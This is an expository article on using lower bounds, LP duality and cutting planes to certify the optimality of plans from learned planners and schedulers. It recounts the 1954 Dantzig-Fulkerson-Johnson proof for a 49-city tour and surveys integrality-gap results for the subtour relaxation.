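# Lower bounds and cutting planes as optimality certificates for learned planners and schedulers

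## What a lower bound proves about a plan

Planning and scheduling problems involve finding the best solution that satisfies a set of rules. A haulage firm wants the shortest routes that reach every customer without overloading a truck. A factory wants to finish its last job as early as possible, and a grid operator wants to meet demand with the cheapest generators that its power lines allow. A solution that satisfies the rules is called feasible. The objective assigns each feasible solution a value to minimize, and a feasible solution is optimal if no other has a lower value.

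A lower bound is a number that provably does not exceed the cost of any feasible solution. If a plan costs 103 and the lower bound is 100, the plan costs at most 3% more than the optimum. This comparison doesn't require knowing the optimum or trusting the planner. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used it in 1954 to prove that their tour of 49 cities was the shortest. Neural networks and language models now produce plans and schedules, mostly without any guarantee of quality, and the same comparison can be used to check them.

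Checking that a plan is feasible takes one pass through it. For delivery routes, a short program checks that every customer is visited and adds up the load on each truck. For a sequence of actions, the tool VAL confirms that the steps can run in order from the starting state and that the goal holds at the end. Optimality is harder to check because it is a claim about every plan that the planner did not propose. Cook (2009), in *Fifty-Plus Years of Combinatorial Integer Programming*, quotes a 1954 *Newsweek* report that put the number of itineraries through 50 cities at 10<sup>62</sup>. Finding one shorter itinerary would refute a claim of optimality, but a long search that finds none does not prove the claim.

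### Relaxations and weak duality

One can obtain a lower bound by solving a relaxation, an easier problem that drops some of the original's rules. Every solution of the original problem is also a solution of the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem's minimum objective value is no greater than the original's and is a lower bound on it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes enlarging the feasible set in this way as the general technique for obtaining lower bounds. If the relaxed optimum also obeys the dropped rules, it is optimal for the original problem too. According to Cook, the mathematician Harold Kuhn made this point about salesman tours in a 1953 lecture.

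Most relaxations used in practice are linear programs, which minimise a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. A mixed-integer program has the same form, but some of its variables must be whole numbers, which lets them represent yes-or-no decisions. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (Çetinkaya, Büyüktahtakın and colleagues, 2025) schedules jobs on a single machine with a variable for each pairing of a job with a position in the queue, which is 1 if the job takes that position and 0 otherwise. If these variables can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. However, a relaxed solution may put half of a job in third place and the other half in seventh.

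A linear program also comes with a compact proof of its own bound. Write the problem as: minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0. Here x is the list of decisions, c lists their costs, and each row of A with its entry in b is one constraint. A dual solution is a list y of multipliers, one for each constraint, that meets two conditions: y ≥ 0 and Aᵀy ≤ c. In words, multiply each constraint by its multiplier and add the results; the sum may not put more weight on any decision than that decision costs. Weak duality is the theorem that b·y is then a lower bound on the cost of every feasible x. Its proof takes three lines:

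1. b·y ≤ (Ax)·y, because Ax ≥ b and no multiplier is negative.
2. (Ax)·y = x·(Aᵀy), because both sides are the same sum in a different order.
3. x·(Aᵀy) ≤ c·x, because Aᵀy ≤ c and no decision variable is negative.

The bound holds for any y that meets the two conditions, whether a solver computed it or a person guessed it, and even if it is not the best one available. It also holds for whole-number solutions, since these are among the feasible x. A further theorem, strong duality, guarantees that whenever a linear program has an optimum, some dual solution gives a bound exactly equal to it. That theorem is harder to prove, but as McConnell and colleagues observe, a user who already has a particular y does not need the theorem. Commercial solvers use rounded arithmetic, so their multipliers may slightly violate a condition. For the traveling salesman problem, McConnell and colleagues describe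 a repair that resets the offending multipliers and raises others until every condition holds, which weakens the bound slightly.

The bound may still be well below the true optimum, because the relaxation allows solutions that the real problem does not. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every true solution satisfies and the current relaxed solution violates. Adding it rules out that relaxed solution and can raise the bound. Branch and bound instead splits the problem into cases that together cover every solution, such as all the tours that use a certain road and all the tours that avoid it, and bounds each case separately. The lowest of these bounds holds for the whole problem.

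### Three jobs on two machines

For example, suppose three jobs of 4 hours each must run on two identical machines, no job can move between machines once it has started, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. A planner puts two jobs on one machine and the third on the other, so the work ends after 8 hours. Could any schedule finish sooner?

We can relax the problem by allowing jobs to be split between the two machines. The jobs total 12 hours of work, so the machine that finishes last must run for at least the average load of 6 hours. This is a simple case of weak duality. If T is the finishing time, each machine gives the constraint that T is at least its load. Multiplying each constraint by ½ and adding them gives T ≥ ½ × 12 = 6. The relaxed problem attains this value when half of every job runs on each machine. The 8-hour schedule is 2 hours, or 33%, above this lower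 bound.

If we restore the rule that jobs stay whole, one of the two machines must take at least two of the three jobs, so T ≥ 8. This inequality is a cut because every real schedule satisfies it but the relaxed solution with T = 6 does not. Adding it raises the lower bound to 8, which equals the schedule's length, so the schedule is optimal.

Branch and bound proves the same bound by splitting the problem into cases. Because the machines are identical, we can assume job A goes on machine 1. If job B also goes there, that machine runs for at least 8 hours. If B goes on machine 2, averaging still gives a bound of only 6 hours, because the relaxation can divide job C equally between the machines. We therefore split this case by where C goes. Either way, C shares a machine with another job, and that machine runs for 8 hours. These three cases cover every schedule, so no schedule finishes in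 under 8 hours. In larger problems the number of cases can grow exponentially, and a good cut can reduce it.

### The certified gap and its two parts

The 33% in the example is a certified gap, which is the plan's cost minus the lower bound, divided by the lower bound. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) divides by the bound because the bound never exceeds the optimum. When costs are positive, the certified gap is therefore at least as large as the plan's true percentage excess over the optimum.

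Several widely used solvers divide by the plan's cost instead of the bound. Gurobi's manual page *MIPGap* gives this formula, and the blog Yet Another Math Programming Consultant (2018) records nearly the same one for CPLEX. Under this convention, the 8-hour schedule with a bound of 6 has a gap of 25%. This is the largest share of the plan's own cost that a better plan could save, but the schedule would be 33% too long if the optimum were 6. A reply in the Gurobi support thread *Weird result in GAP with negative best objective values* adds that GAMS divides by the larger of the cost and the bound, and SCIP by the smaller. For positive costs, SCIP's figure equals the certified gap. Comparing percentages across systems therefore requires knowing which denominator each one uses.

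Whatever the divisor, the numerator has two parts:

cost − bound = (cost − optimum) + (optimum − bound)

The first bracket is the plan's true excess, and the second is the looseness of the bound. Neither can be negative, so each is at most their sum, as Klamkin and colleagues point out. With a valid bound, the sum therefore never understates the plan's excess, though a loose bound can make a good plan look bad.

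The gap between a plan and its lower bound does not show how much is due to the plan and how much to a loose bound. In the three-job example, the first certificate had an 8-hour schedule and a 6-hour bound, and the whole gap was due to the loose bound. Now suppose there are four jobs of 4, 4, 2 and 2 hours, and a planner puts both long jobs on the same machine. The schedule again takes 8 hours and averaging again gives a bound of 6, but putting one long job and one short job on each machine would take only 6 hours, so the whole gap is due to the plan. Since both certificates have the same numbers, only a better plan or a better bound can distinguish the two cases.

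In practice, a plan can be optimal even when its gap is large. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* warns that the solver sometimes finds the optimal solution early, while the gap is still 40%, and spends the rest of the run raising the bound. A user who discarded plans with large gaps would therefore discard some optimal ones.

### Proofs that do not depend on the planner

McConnell and colleagues call a program that supplies this sort of evidence a certifying algorithm. Along with its answer, it returns a witness, which is data that a checker can use to confirm that the answer is correct for that input. Their introductory example is testing whether the points of a network can be given two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If they can, the witness is the colouring. If they can't, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot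 alternate. Once an algorithm has found the loop, a checker only has to follow it and count its links.

For a plan, the witness is whatever establishes the bound: a list of multipliers, perhaps with some cuts and a division into cases. The checker confirms that the plan is feasible, that the cuts are valid, that the cases cover every possibility and that the bound in each case is at least the cost of the plan. McConnell and colleagues set out this procedure for hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, starting with a plan from a heuristic, a method that tends to give good answers without any guarantee. The proof does not depend on how the heuristic works, so the heuristic can be secret, run on a remote server that the user has no reason to trust, or even have been tampered with. If its output passes the check, the user has a correct answer.

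Lower bounds are an attractive way to certify plans from learned planners, whose inner workings are opaque even to the people who trained them. The planner doesn't have to produce a proof itself, because a network can propose the schedule and a conventional solver can supply the bound.

Anyone relying on a certificate still has to trust the checker and the statement of the problem. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting program. A checker that confirms only that the output is in order would pass a program that threw away half of the items, so the checker also has to compare the output with the original list, preferably using a private copy. Similarly, a bound applies only to the problem as written. If the written problem leaves out one of the factory's rules, the factory may be unable to run a schedule that has been proved optimal.

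### The learned planners at issue

An optimisation proxy is a trained network that maps a problem's data directly to a proposed solution. Van Hentenryck (2025) explains in *Optimization Learning* that proxies are useful because many engineering systems change slowly, so their operators repeatedly solve almost the same problem. A standard example is economic dispatch, the choice of output for each generator on a grid, which US operators solve every five minutes. A network alone will usually violate some constraint, such as the balance of supply and demand, so the proxy ends in a repair layer that moves the output to a feasible point. This layer makes the solution feasible but doesn't guarantee that its cost is close to the minimum.

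Neural route builders do a similar job for deliveries. Some choose customers one at a time, and others score every possible link at once and assemble a route from the scores. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 such methods and classifies them all as heuristics whose rules are learned from data rather than written by hand. In the survey's tests of how well representative methods generalise, many did worse than very simple procedures such as always driving to the nearest unvisited customer.

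Language models can also write out plans directly, step by step, from a formal description of the available actions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner in the comparison. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. They know of no fully generative method that guarantees optimality. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report the share of valid plans separately from how far those plans exceed the known optimal cost.

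In the remaining family, the AI writes a program that makes the plans. *SimpleEvol* (2026) describes this as a search through a space of programs. A language model proposes a heuristic, such as a rule that might choose the next city in a traveling salesman problem, an evaluator scores it, and the score guides the next proposal. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) traces the approach to three systems from 2024: FunSearch, which evolves functions inside a fixed program; EoH, which also evolves the ideas behind the code; and ReEvo, which adds a reflection step.

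### One good output, or a good system

A lower bound can show how good a particular plan is, but not whether the planner that made it will do well on every input it could receive. McConnell and colleagues state that an accepted witness shows the program worked on that instance and leaves open how it will do on others. A thousand certified schedules are encouraging, but they don't prove that the next one will be good.

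Klamkin and colleagues cite findings that proxies with an average excess below 1% can exceed the optimum by more than 100% on some inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A grid operator cannot recognize such an input from the average, but a bound computed for that input gives a warning because the certified gap is always at least as large as the true excess. Guaranteeing a limit on the excess for all inputs in advance requires a different kind of proof, such as a worst-case analysis of the trained network.

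Çetinkaya and colleagues had a language model develop rules for the single-machine problem on small instances, starting with 25 jobs, and then applied the rules to instances with as many as 500. They measured the results by optimality gaps from a mixed-integer program, which is stricter than the usual comparison with other heuristics, but their exact methods became intractable above 100 jobs. Good results at 25 jobs don't prove that the rules work well at 500, where it takes a lot of computation to find a bound that shows how close even a single schedule is to optimal.

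## The 1954 proof that a 49-city tour was shortest

The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to its starting point. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, solved it for 49 American cities, one in each of the 48 states plus Washington, D.C. They worked by hand at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and took only a few weeks, according to *Newsweek*.

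Dantzig and colleagues built their proof on Kuhn's observation that if the best solution of a relaxation is a tour, it must be the shortest tour. Kuhn had been looking for a complete list of linear inequalities that describes the tours exactly, so that a linear program would always return a tour. For five cities there are only 24 tours, counting each direction separately, but the list has 390 inequalities. In *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* (2012), Cook quotes Kuhn as calling this "a very discouraging fact" and reports that the list for ten cities has more than 51 billion. Dantzig and colleagues did not need the complete list. They added an inequality only when every tour satisfied it and the current relaxed solution violated it, and they stopped when no relaxed solution was shorter than their tour.

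### The relaxation and its loop conditions

The relaxation has one variable for each pair of cities. In a tour, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the salesman drives directly between cities i and j, in either direction, and 0 otherwise. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two cities, the length of the tour is the sum of dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over all pairs. Every city on a tour has exactly two links, one for arriving and one for leaving, which gives one equation per city:

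Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 2 for every city i.

These degree equations and the condition xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 make up the first relaxation. It drops the rules that each variable must be 0 or 1 and that the links must form a single circuit.

A relaxed solution can therefore consist of several separate loops. Dantzig and colleagues excluded these with what they called loop conditions, which later authors call subtour inequalities. Choose any set S of k cities out of the n on the list. A closed loop through just these cities uses k links inside S, but a tour can use at most k − 1, because it also has to leave S and come back. The condition has three equivalent forms:

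- The links with both ends in S total at most k − 1.
- The links with both ends outside S total at most n − k − 1.
- The links between S and the other cities total at least 2.

Their equivalence follows from the degree equations. Adding these equations for the cities in S counts every link inside S twice and every link out of S once, so twice the inside total plus the crossing total equals 2k. The inside total is therefore at most k − 1 exactly when the crossing total is at least 2. The same sum over the remaining cities gives the second form. If S has only two cities, the first form is xᵢⱼ ≤ 1, which rules out driving back and forth between them.

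A problem with 42 cities has about 2.2 trillion loop conditions. Even imposing all of them does not guarantee a tour, because a solution to the relaxed problem can still use fractions of links.

### A proof for five cities

Dantzig and colleagues explained their method on small maps. In their second example, the candidate tour visits cities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in order. Its links have lengths 5, 5, 8, 6 and 8, so its total length is 32. Of the unused links, 1–3 has length 6, 1–4 and 3–5 have length at least 8, and 2–4 and 2–5 have length at least 7.

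To prove that no tour is cheaper, they gave each city i a number pᵢ, which they called its potential. Suppose that pᵢ + pⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ for every link. Then every tour costs at least twice the sum of the potentials:

Σ dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≥ Σ (pᵢ + pⱼ)xᵢⱼ = 2 Σ pᵢ

The last step holds because every city has two links, so its potential appears twice. This is weak duality again, with the potentials as multipliers on the degree equations.

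The bound reaches 32 only if the potentials at the two ends of each link in the tour add up to that link's length: p₁ + p₂ = 5, p₂ + p₃ = 5, p₃ + p₄ = 8, p₄ + p₅ = 6 and p₅ + p₁ = 8. The only solution is 5, 0, 5, 3, 3. These potentials sum to 16, and twice 16 is 32. But p₁ + p₃ is 10, while link 1–3 has a length of only 6, so these potentials can't prove the bound.

The failure also points to a shorter relaxed solution that uses link 1–3. If x₁₃ rises from 0 to θ and the tour's links are adjusted to keep every city's total at 2, then x₃₄ and x₅₁ fall to 1 − θ, x₄₅ rises to 1 + θ, and x₁₂ and x₂₃ stay at 1. The total length falls by 4θ. At θ = 1 it is 28, and the solution has split into two loops: a triangle through cities 1, 2 and 3, and a return trip between 4 and 5.

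No tour contains that return trip, so x₄₅ ≤ 1 is a cut. Dantzig and colleagues added it with its own multiplier, which gave them six multipliers to match six distances, those of the five tour links and of link 1–3. Solving gives potentials of 3, 2, 3, 5 and 5, and a multiplier of −4 on the cut, which is negative because the cut is an upper limit.

| Link | Distance | First potentials | Final potentials and cut |
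|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 2–3 | 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 3–4 | 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 4–5 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 5 − 4 = 6 |
| 5–1 | 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 1–3 | 6 | 5 + 5 = **10** | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 1–4 | at least 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 3–5 | at least 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 2–4 | at least 7 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 2–5 | at least 7 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

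No total in the last column exceeds the corresponding distance. The potentials sum to 18, so every tour has length at least 2 × 18 − 4x₄₅. Since x₄₅ is at most 1, this bound is at least 36 − 4 = 32, and the tour is optimal. A reader can check this with ten small sums.

Cook's book describes Michael Jünger and William Pulleyblank's geometric picture of such proofs. Each city is the centre of a disc, and no two discs overlap. A tour must enter and leave every disc, so it is at least twice as long as the sum of the radii. In the five-city example, radii of 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3 give the bound of 28. These discs leave a gap at least 2 wide between the discs of cities 4 and 5 and those of the other three cities. Jünger and Pulleyblank call such a gap a moat. Every tour must cross it at least twice, which adds 4 and raises the bound to 32. The moat is the same cut as x₄₅ ≤ 1, written in the third form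 of the loop condition.

### From 49 cities to 42

For the 49-city problem, Dantzig and colleagues first dropped seven cities: Baltimore, Wilmington, Philadelphia, Newark, New York, Hartford and Providence. This is a relaxation, because skipping stops cannot make a route longer, so the shortest tour of the remaining 42 cities is no longer than the shortest tour of all 49. In their atlas, the shortest road from Washington to Boston ran through all seven. Their best 42-city tour used that road, so the salesman could visit the dropped cities without driving any farther. Cook calls dropping them a bit of a gamble, because the 49-city problem would have remained unsolved if the best tour had avoided that road.

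The 42-city tour measures 699 units on a rescaled table of distances. The proof that no tour is shorter uses 42 degree equations and 25 further relations. Sixteen of these each limit a single link to at most 1, and seven are loop conditions on larger sets of cities, such as the four northernmost New England cities on the list. The last two are special inequalities that Irving Glicksberg, a RAND colleague, helped the team find.

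The original team moved through the relaxed solutions one step at a time, starting from their tour. Cook later recomputed the problem as a modern solver would, finding the best relaxed solution after each cut. The starting relaxation has the degree equations and a limit of 1 on every link.

| Cuts added | Lower bound | Certified gap of the 699-unit tour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 641 | 9.0% |
| 1 loop condition | 676 | 3.4% |
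| 2 loop conditions | 681 | 2.6% |
| 3 loop conditions | 682.5 | 2.4% |
| 4 loop conditions | 686 | 1.9% |
| 5 loop conditions | 686 | 1.9% |
| 6 loop conditions | 688 | 1.6% |
| 7 loop conditions | 697 | 0.3% |
| 7 loop conditions and 1 other cut | 698 | 0.1% |
| 7 loop conditions and 2 other cuts | 699 | 0% |

Sauerwald (2015), in *Case Study*, reports the same first four bounds. The tour never changed, so the initial 9% gap came entirely from the loose bound. The first cut closed more than half of the gap, while the fifth removed a relaxed solution without raising the bound. After seven loop conditions had been added, the relaxed solution satisfied all 2.2 trillion possible loop conditions, so raising the bound above 697 required a different kind of cut.

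### Excluding a fractional solution

Dantzig and colleagues drew one of the solutions that satisfy every degree equation and loop condition but use some links only fractionally. Its length is 698, one unit less than their tour, so no combination of loop conditions could have proved a bound of 699.

One of the special inequalities excludes the fractional solution. In the original, it limits a weighted sum of all the links to at most 42, counting the link between Denver and Cheyenne twice, the links on a certain list zero times, and all other links once. The degree equations already make the unweighted total 42, so the inequality means that the weight on Denver–Cheyenne may not exceed the total weight on the listed links, as it does in the fractional solution.

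To show that every tour obeys it, suppose that a tour uses Denver–Cheyenne and none of the listed links. The list contains Des Moines–Kansas City and most of the links that touch any of six cities in the middle of the country. It also contains most of the links between the eastern and southern cities and the rest. So few links remain that the tour has almost no choices:

1. Only two links still connect the eastern and southern cities to the rest, Milwaukee–Minneapolis and Oklahoma City–Dallas, so the tour uses both.
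2. Des Moines must connect to Minneapolis and Omaha, and Kansas City to Topeka and Oklahoma City.
3. Santa Fe must connect to Phoenix and Denver.
4. Topeka needs a second link, and the only candidates are Denver, Oklahoma City and Omaha. Denver and Oklahoma City already have two links each.
5. Linking Topeka to Omaha closes a loop that runs through the Midwest, the South and the East but misses Denver, Cheyenne and the rest of the West.

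Every option fails, so no such tour exists and the inequality is valid. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues describe the arguments for the two special inequalities as ad hoc in *On the Solution of Traveling Salesman Problems*. These arguments are harder to check than the rest of the proof because each special inequality needs its own chain of reasoning, whereas one counting argument covers every loop condition. If either special inequality were invalid, the bound of 699 could be wrong even if the arithmetic were correct.

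*George Dantzig's contributions to integer programming* (Grötschel and Nemhauser, 2008) describes the two inequalities as essentially what researchers now call comb inequalities, which have a general proof. The simplest case has three sets of cities that do not overlap, called the teeth, and a fourth set, the handle, that contains some but not all of the cities in each tooth. The loop conditions require a tour to cross each of the four borders at least twice, or eight times in all, but every tour must make at least ten crossings. If a tour crosses each tooth's border only twice, it visits each tooth in a single stretch, and each stretch crosses the handle's border at least once. The handle's border is then crossed at least three times, and therefore at least four, because a closed route crosses any border an even number of times. If the tour instead crosses some tooth's border four or more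 times, the teeth account for at least eight crossings and the handle adds at least two. Cook finished the recomputation with two cuts of this kind. The relaxed solution of length 697 had only nine crossings for the first of them.

### The missing half unit

The multipliers in the 1954 proof do not quite meet the conditions for a valid bound of 699. One of them, on the limit for the link between Omaha and Des Moines, is +½ when it should be zero or negative. All the others have the right sign. The multipliers therefore prove only that a tour's length is at least

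699 − ½(1 − x),

where x is 1 if the tour uses the Omaha–Des Moines link and 0 if it does not. In the worst case the bound is 698.5.

Every distance in the table is a whole number, so every tour's length is too. A tour at least 698.5 units long must therefore be at least 699, which completes the proof. Dantzig and colleagues also checked whether any other tour was equally short. Such a tour could use only the links on their map of the proof and seven others, so they listed the possible tours and found no other as short as their own.

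### Bounding the excess before the proof is complete

The half unit is a small case of what Dantzig and colleagues called an estimation procedure, which turns an unfinished proof into a bound. The procedure starts, as before, with multipliers whose totals match the distances on the tour's own links. For every other link, it subtracts the total of the link's multipliers from the link's distance. This difference, now called the link's reduced cost, is the amount that using the link adds to a tour's length in the proof's accounting. A finished proof has no negative reduced costs. In an unfinished one, E is the sum of the sizes of the negative reduced costs, plus any savings from cuts whose multipliers have the wrong sign. A tour can use each link at most once, so no tour can be more than E shorter than the current one.

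With the first potentials in the five-city example, only link 1–3 had a negative reduced cost, −4. So E is 4, and even this failed attempt proves that every tour has length at least 28. The certified gap is 4/28, or 14%.

E can also be used to eliminate links. If a link's reduced cost is greater than E, including it adds more length than the rest of the tour could save, so no shorter tour contains it. As the cuts improve, E shrinks and more links drop out, until few enough tours remain to list by hand. Dantzig and colleagues reported that this approach could also have handled the 49-city problem. After adding a few loop conditions, they could have listed the remaining cases instead of using the special inequalities, which would have made the proof shorter.

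Readers asked so many questions about this step that Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson explained it again in *On a Linear Programming-Combinatorial Approach to the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1958). They used a ten-city problem from an article by L. L. Barachet, whose method improved a tour step by step but could not guarantee that the result was optimal. Starting from Barachet's first tour and using only degree equations and link limits, they reached a tour for which only two links had negative reduced costs, −6 for link 4–6 and −1 for link 3–6. E was therefore 7, and any shorter tour had to use at least one of these two links. Dropping link 1–2 would have added 23 units and dropping link 6–8 would have added 24. Both increases exceed E, so any shorter tour also had to keep links 1–2 and 6–8.

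The rest of the proof rules out the remaining possibilities in a few steps. City 1 had only two links left, to cities 2 and 7, so a shorter tour would need both. City 2 then had to connect to 3, since connecting it to 7 would close a loop of three cities. City 7 had to connect to 6 or 8, which were linked to each other. In either case, adding link 3–6 would close a loop too early, so city 3 had to connect to 4. The same reasoning then ruled out link 4–6, so no tour was shorter than Barachet's final one.

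The 1958 paper also gives some early evidence on how often the simplest relaxation, with only degree equations and link limits, is enough. Leola Cutler used RAND's JOHNNIAC computer to solve this relaxation for 100 ten-city problems with random distances. The optimum was a tour in 56 cases, which therefore needed no further cuts. It was a set of separate loops in 40 cases and a fractional solution in 4. The experiment offers little guidance about larger problems or real road maps.

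### The rounded table

The proof applies to an adjusted table of distances. For each pair of cities, Dantzig and colleagues subtracted 11 from the mileage, divided the result by 17 and rounded to the nearest whole number. They wanted every entry to be below 256 so that a computer could store the table compactly, but they never used this property.

The subtraction and division don't change the order of the tours by length, because every tour has 42 links and so loses the same 462 miles before the division. The team acknowledged that rounding, however, could make a tour optimal in the table that was not optimal in miles. Each entry can be off by half a unit, or 8.5 miles, so the errors could add up to 357 miles over 42 links. The published length of 12,345 miles comes from converting the rounded total back into miles (17 × 699 + 462), so it has the same uncertainty.

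The last step of the proof also relies on the rounding. On the original scale, the missing half unit would be 8.5 miles, and using whole-mile distances would not have closed that gap without better multipliers. The team therefore proved the tour shortest for the rounded table, but only approximately shortest for the roads. The table is still available, for example in GAMS's sample model *TSP Solution with Subtour Elimination*, which records the same optimum of 699. Anyone can confirm the tour's length by adding up its 42 entries.

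### Where the tour came from

The 1954 paper does not explain how its authors found the tour. In a preliminary version that Cook quotes, they describe the first step as "Pick a tour x which looks good". Grötschel and Nemhauser write that the tour was a lucky guess. Dantzig later said in lectures that he and his coauthors had built a wooden model with a peg for each city and compared routes by wrapping a string around the pegs. The string measured straight-line distances, but the problem used a table of road distances, so the model could not prove which tour was shortest.

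None of this affects the proof, which uses only the tour's length. Other tours of the same cities can also be compared with the bound of 699. Cook tried several simple rules on the 42-city table. Starting in Phoenix and always driving to the nearest unvisited city produced a tour of 1,013 units, 45% above the bound. Another rule, which starts with a small loop and repeatedly adds the city farthest from it, produced a tour of 778 units, 11% above the bound.

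A good guess made the proof easier to find, because the team never had to replace their tour. But the method can also start from a worse tour. In a six-city example, Dantzig and colleagues began with a tour of length 23, and the same steps led them to one of length 22, which they proved optimal. The following summer, John Robacker of RAND solved several nine-city problems from random starting tours to test whether the team's success had depended on a lucky start. Cook does not find such small examples very convincing. Glenn Martin provided better evidence that the result itself did not depend on luck when he solved the 49-city problem again in 1966 by a different method. He had a computer find whole-number solutions of a relaxation and added violated loop conditions by hand over three rounds.

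The 49-city proof showed that 25 inequalities, chosen from trillions, can be enough to certify a plan that nobody could have checked by listing the alternatives. Later researchers used the same approach for tours of tens of thousands of cities. But one solved problem does not show how many cuts the next one will need, or whether anyone will be able to find them. Dantzig and colleagues claimed only that their approach works "sometimes, at least", and wrote that they had left practically every theoretical question about the problem unanswered.

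## What theory says about tightness and proof length

Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson left open how far a relaxation's bound can fall below the length of the shortest tour, and how many cuts are needed to close the gap. Later theorems give bounds on both. The theorems on tightness hold for every instance, including those new to a learned planner, but the theorems on proof length show only that some instances need long proofs.

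### The integrality gap

The integrality gap of a linear relaxation is the worst ratio, over all instances, between the true optimum and the relaxation's optimum. It limits how far from optimal a loose bound can make an optimal plan appear. If the integrality gap is 1.5, an optimal plan has a certified gap of at most 50%, so any plan with a larger certified gap is not optimal.

For tours, most of the theory concerns the subtour relaxation, which consists of the degree equations and every loop condition. Its optimum is the subtour bound. In the 42-city problem, this bound was 697 and the shortest tour was 699. Sosso, Bernardelli and Gualandi (2025), in *The Cloven Traveling Salesman*, note that the ratio of the shortest tour's length to the subtour bound has no limit if the distances can be arbitrary. The theorems therefore usually assume metric distances, meaning that a detour through a third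 city is never shorter than the direct trip. Unless stated otherwise, they also assume that each distance is the same in both directions.

A standard family of examples shows how loose the subtour bound can be even then. *A 4/3-Approximation Algorithm for Half-Integral Cycle Cut Instances of the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2022) uses it to illustrate the worst ratio known. Each example has two triangles of cities, with each corner of one connected to the matching corner of the other by a path of k roads. Every road, including the sides of the triangles, is 1 mile long, and the distance between two cities is the shortest route along the roads. With k = 10 there are 33 cities, six at the corners and nine more on each of the three paths.

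The best relaxed solution puts a weight of 1 on every path road and ½ on every triangle side. The weights at each city add up to 2, and the solution satisfies every loop condition. Its length is 30 × 1 + 6 × ½ = 33 miles. No relaxed solution can be shorter, because the degree equations fix the total weight at 33 and every link is at least 1 mile long.

The shortest tour is 42 miles. A round trip must cross between the triangles an even number of times, so it cannot travel each of the three paths exactly once. The best it can do is this:

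1. Travel two of the paths once each, for 20 miles.
2. Cover the third path by driving in from its ends and turning back. This leaves one road unused and uses the other nine twice, for 18 miles.
3. Use two sides of each triangle to connect the pieces, for 4 miles.

Driving the whole third path in both directions would save one triangle side but add 2 miles, for a total of 43. A round trip that travels none of the paths exactly once needs at least 56 miles on the paths alone.

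An optimal tour of these 33 cities therefore has a certified gap of 9/33, or 27%. For general k the ratio is (4k + 2)/(3k + 3), which approaches 4/3 as the paths get longer. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) constructs points in the plane, with straight-line distances, whose ratio also converges to 4/3.

A comb inequality excludes the 33-mile solution. The handle is one triangle, and each of the three teeth is a corner of that triangle plus the next city on its path. The relaxed solution crosses the handle's border three times and each tooth's border twice, for a total of nine crossings, but every tour needs at least ten. Cook found the same shortfall in the 42-city problem at 697.

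### From three halves towards four thirds

Laurence Wolsey proved in 1980 that the subtour relaxation's integrality gap is at most 3/2. Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026), in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm*, outline the argument, which builds a tour and compares each part of it with the subtour bound:

1. Find the shortest tree, a network that connects all n cities without any loops. Multiplying the relaxed solution by (n − 1)/n gives a weighted average of trees, so the shortest tree is no longer than the subtour bound.
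2. Some cities have an odd number of links in the tree. Pair these cities up as cheaply as possible and add a link between each pair. Half of the relaxed solution crosses every border with a total weight of at least 1, which is enough to show that the pairing costs at most half the subtour bound.
3. Every city now has an even number of links, so a closed walk can use each link once. Skip any city that the walk has already visited. With metric distances, this never makes the walk longer.

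For any metric instance of the traveling salesman problem, a construction that Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov each published in the 1970s produces a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the subtour bound. The shortest tour is therefore also at most 1.5 times the bound. The construction runs in polynomial time, so a computer can quickly find a tour and certify that it is at most 50% longer than the shortest one.

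Wolsey's theorem also gives a minimum for how far a bad plan is from optimal. Suppose a learned planner's tour has a certified gap of 80% against the subtour bound. The tour's length is 1.8 times the bound and the optimal length is at most 1.5 times the bound, so the tour is at least 20% longer than optimal.

The 3/2 limit stood for four decades until *A (Slightly) Improved Bound on the Integrality Gap of the Subtour LP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2021) lowered it by slightly more than 10<sup>−36</sup>. Their algorithm draws a random tree instead of using the shortest one. It chooses the most random distribution over trees that uses each link about as often as its weight in the relaxed solution. They proved that the pairing step then adds a length of slightly less than half the bound on average. The same team had already shown that the algorithm beats 3/2 when compared with the shortest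 tour. That earlier proof used the unknown shortest tour to limit the length added by the pairing, so it did not improve the limit on the integrality gap.

The online table *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant* lists a later improvement of 2.18 × 10<sup>−34</sup> by Gurvits, Klein and Leake. The September 2026 preprint *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* improves the constant again. For a user certifying a plan, the guarantee is still effectively 50%.

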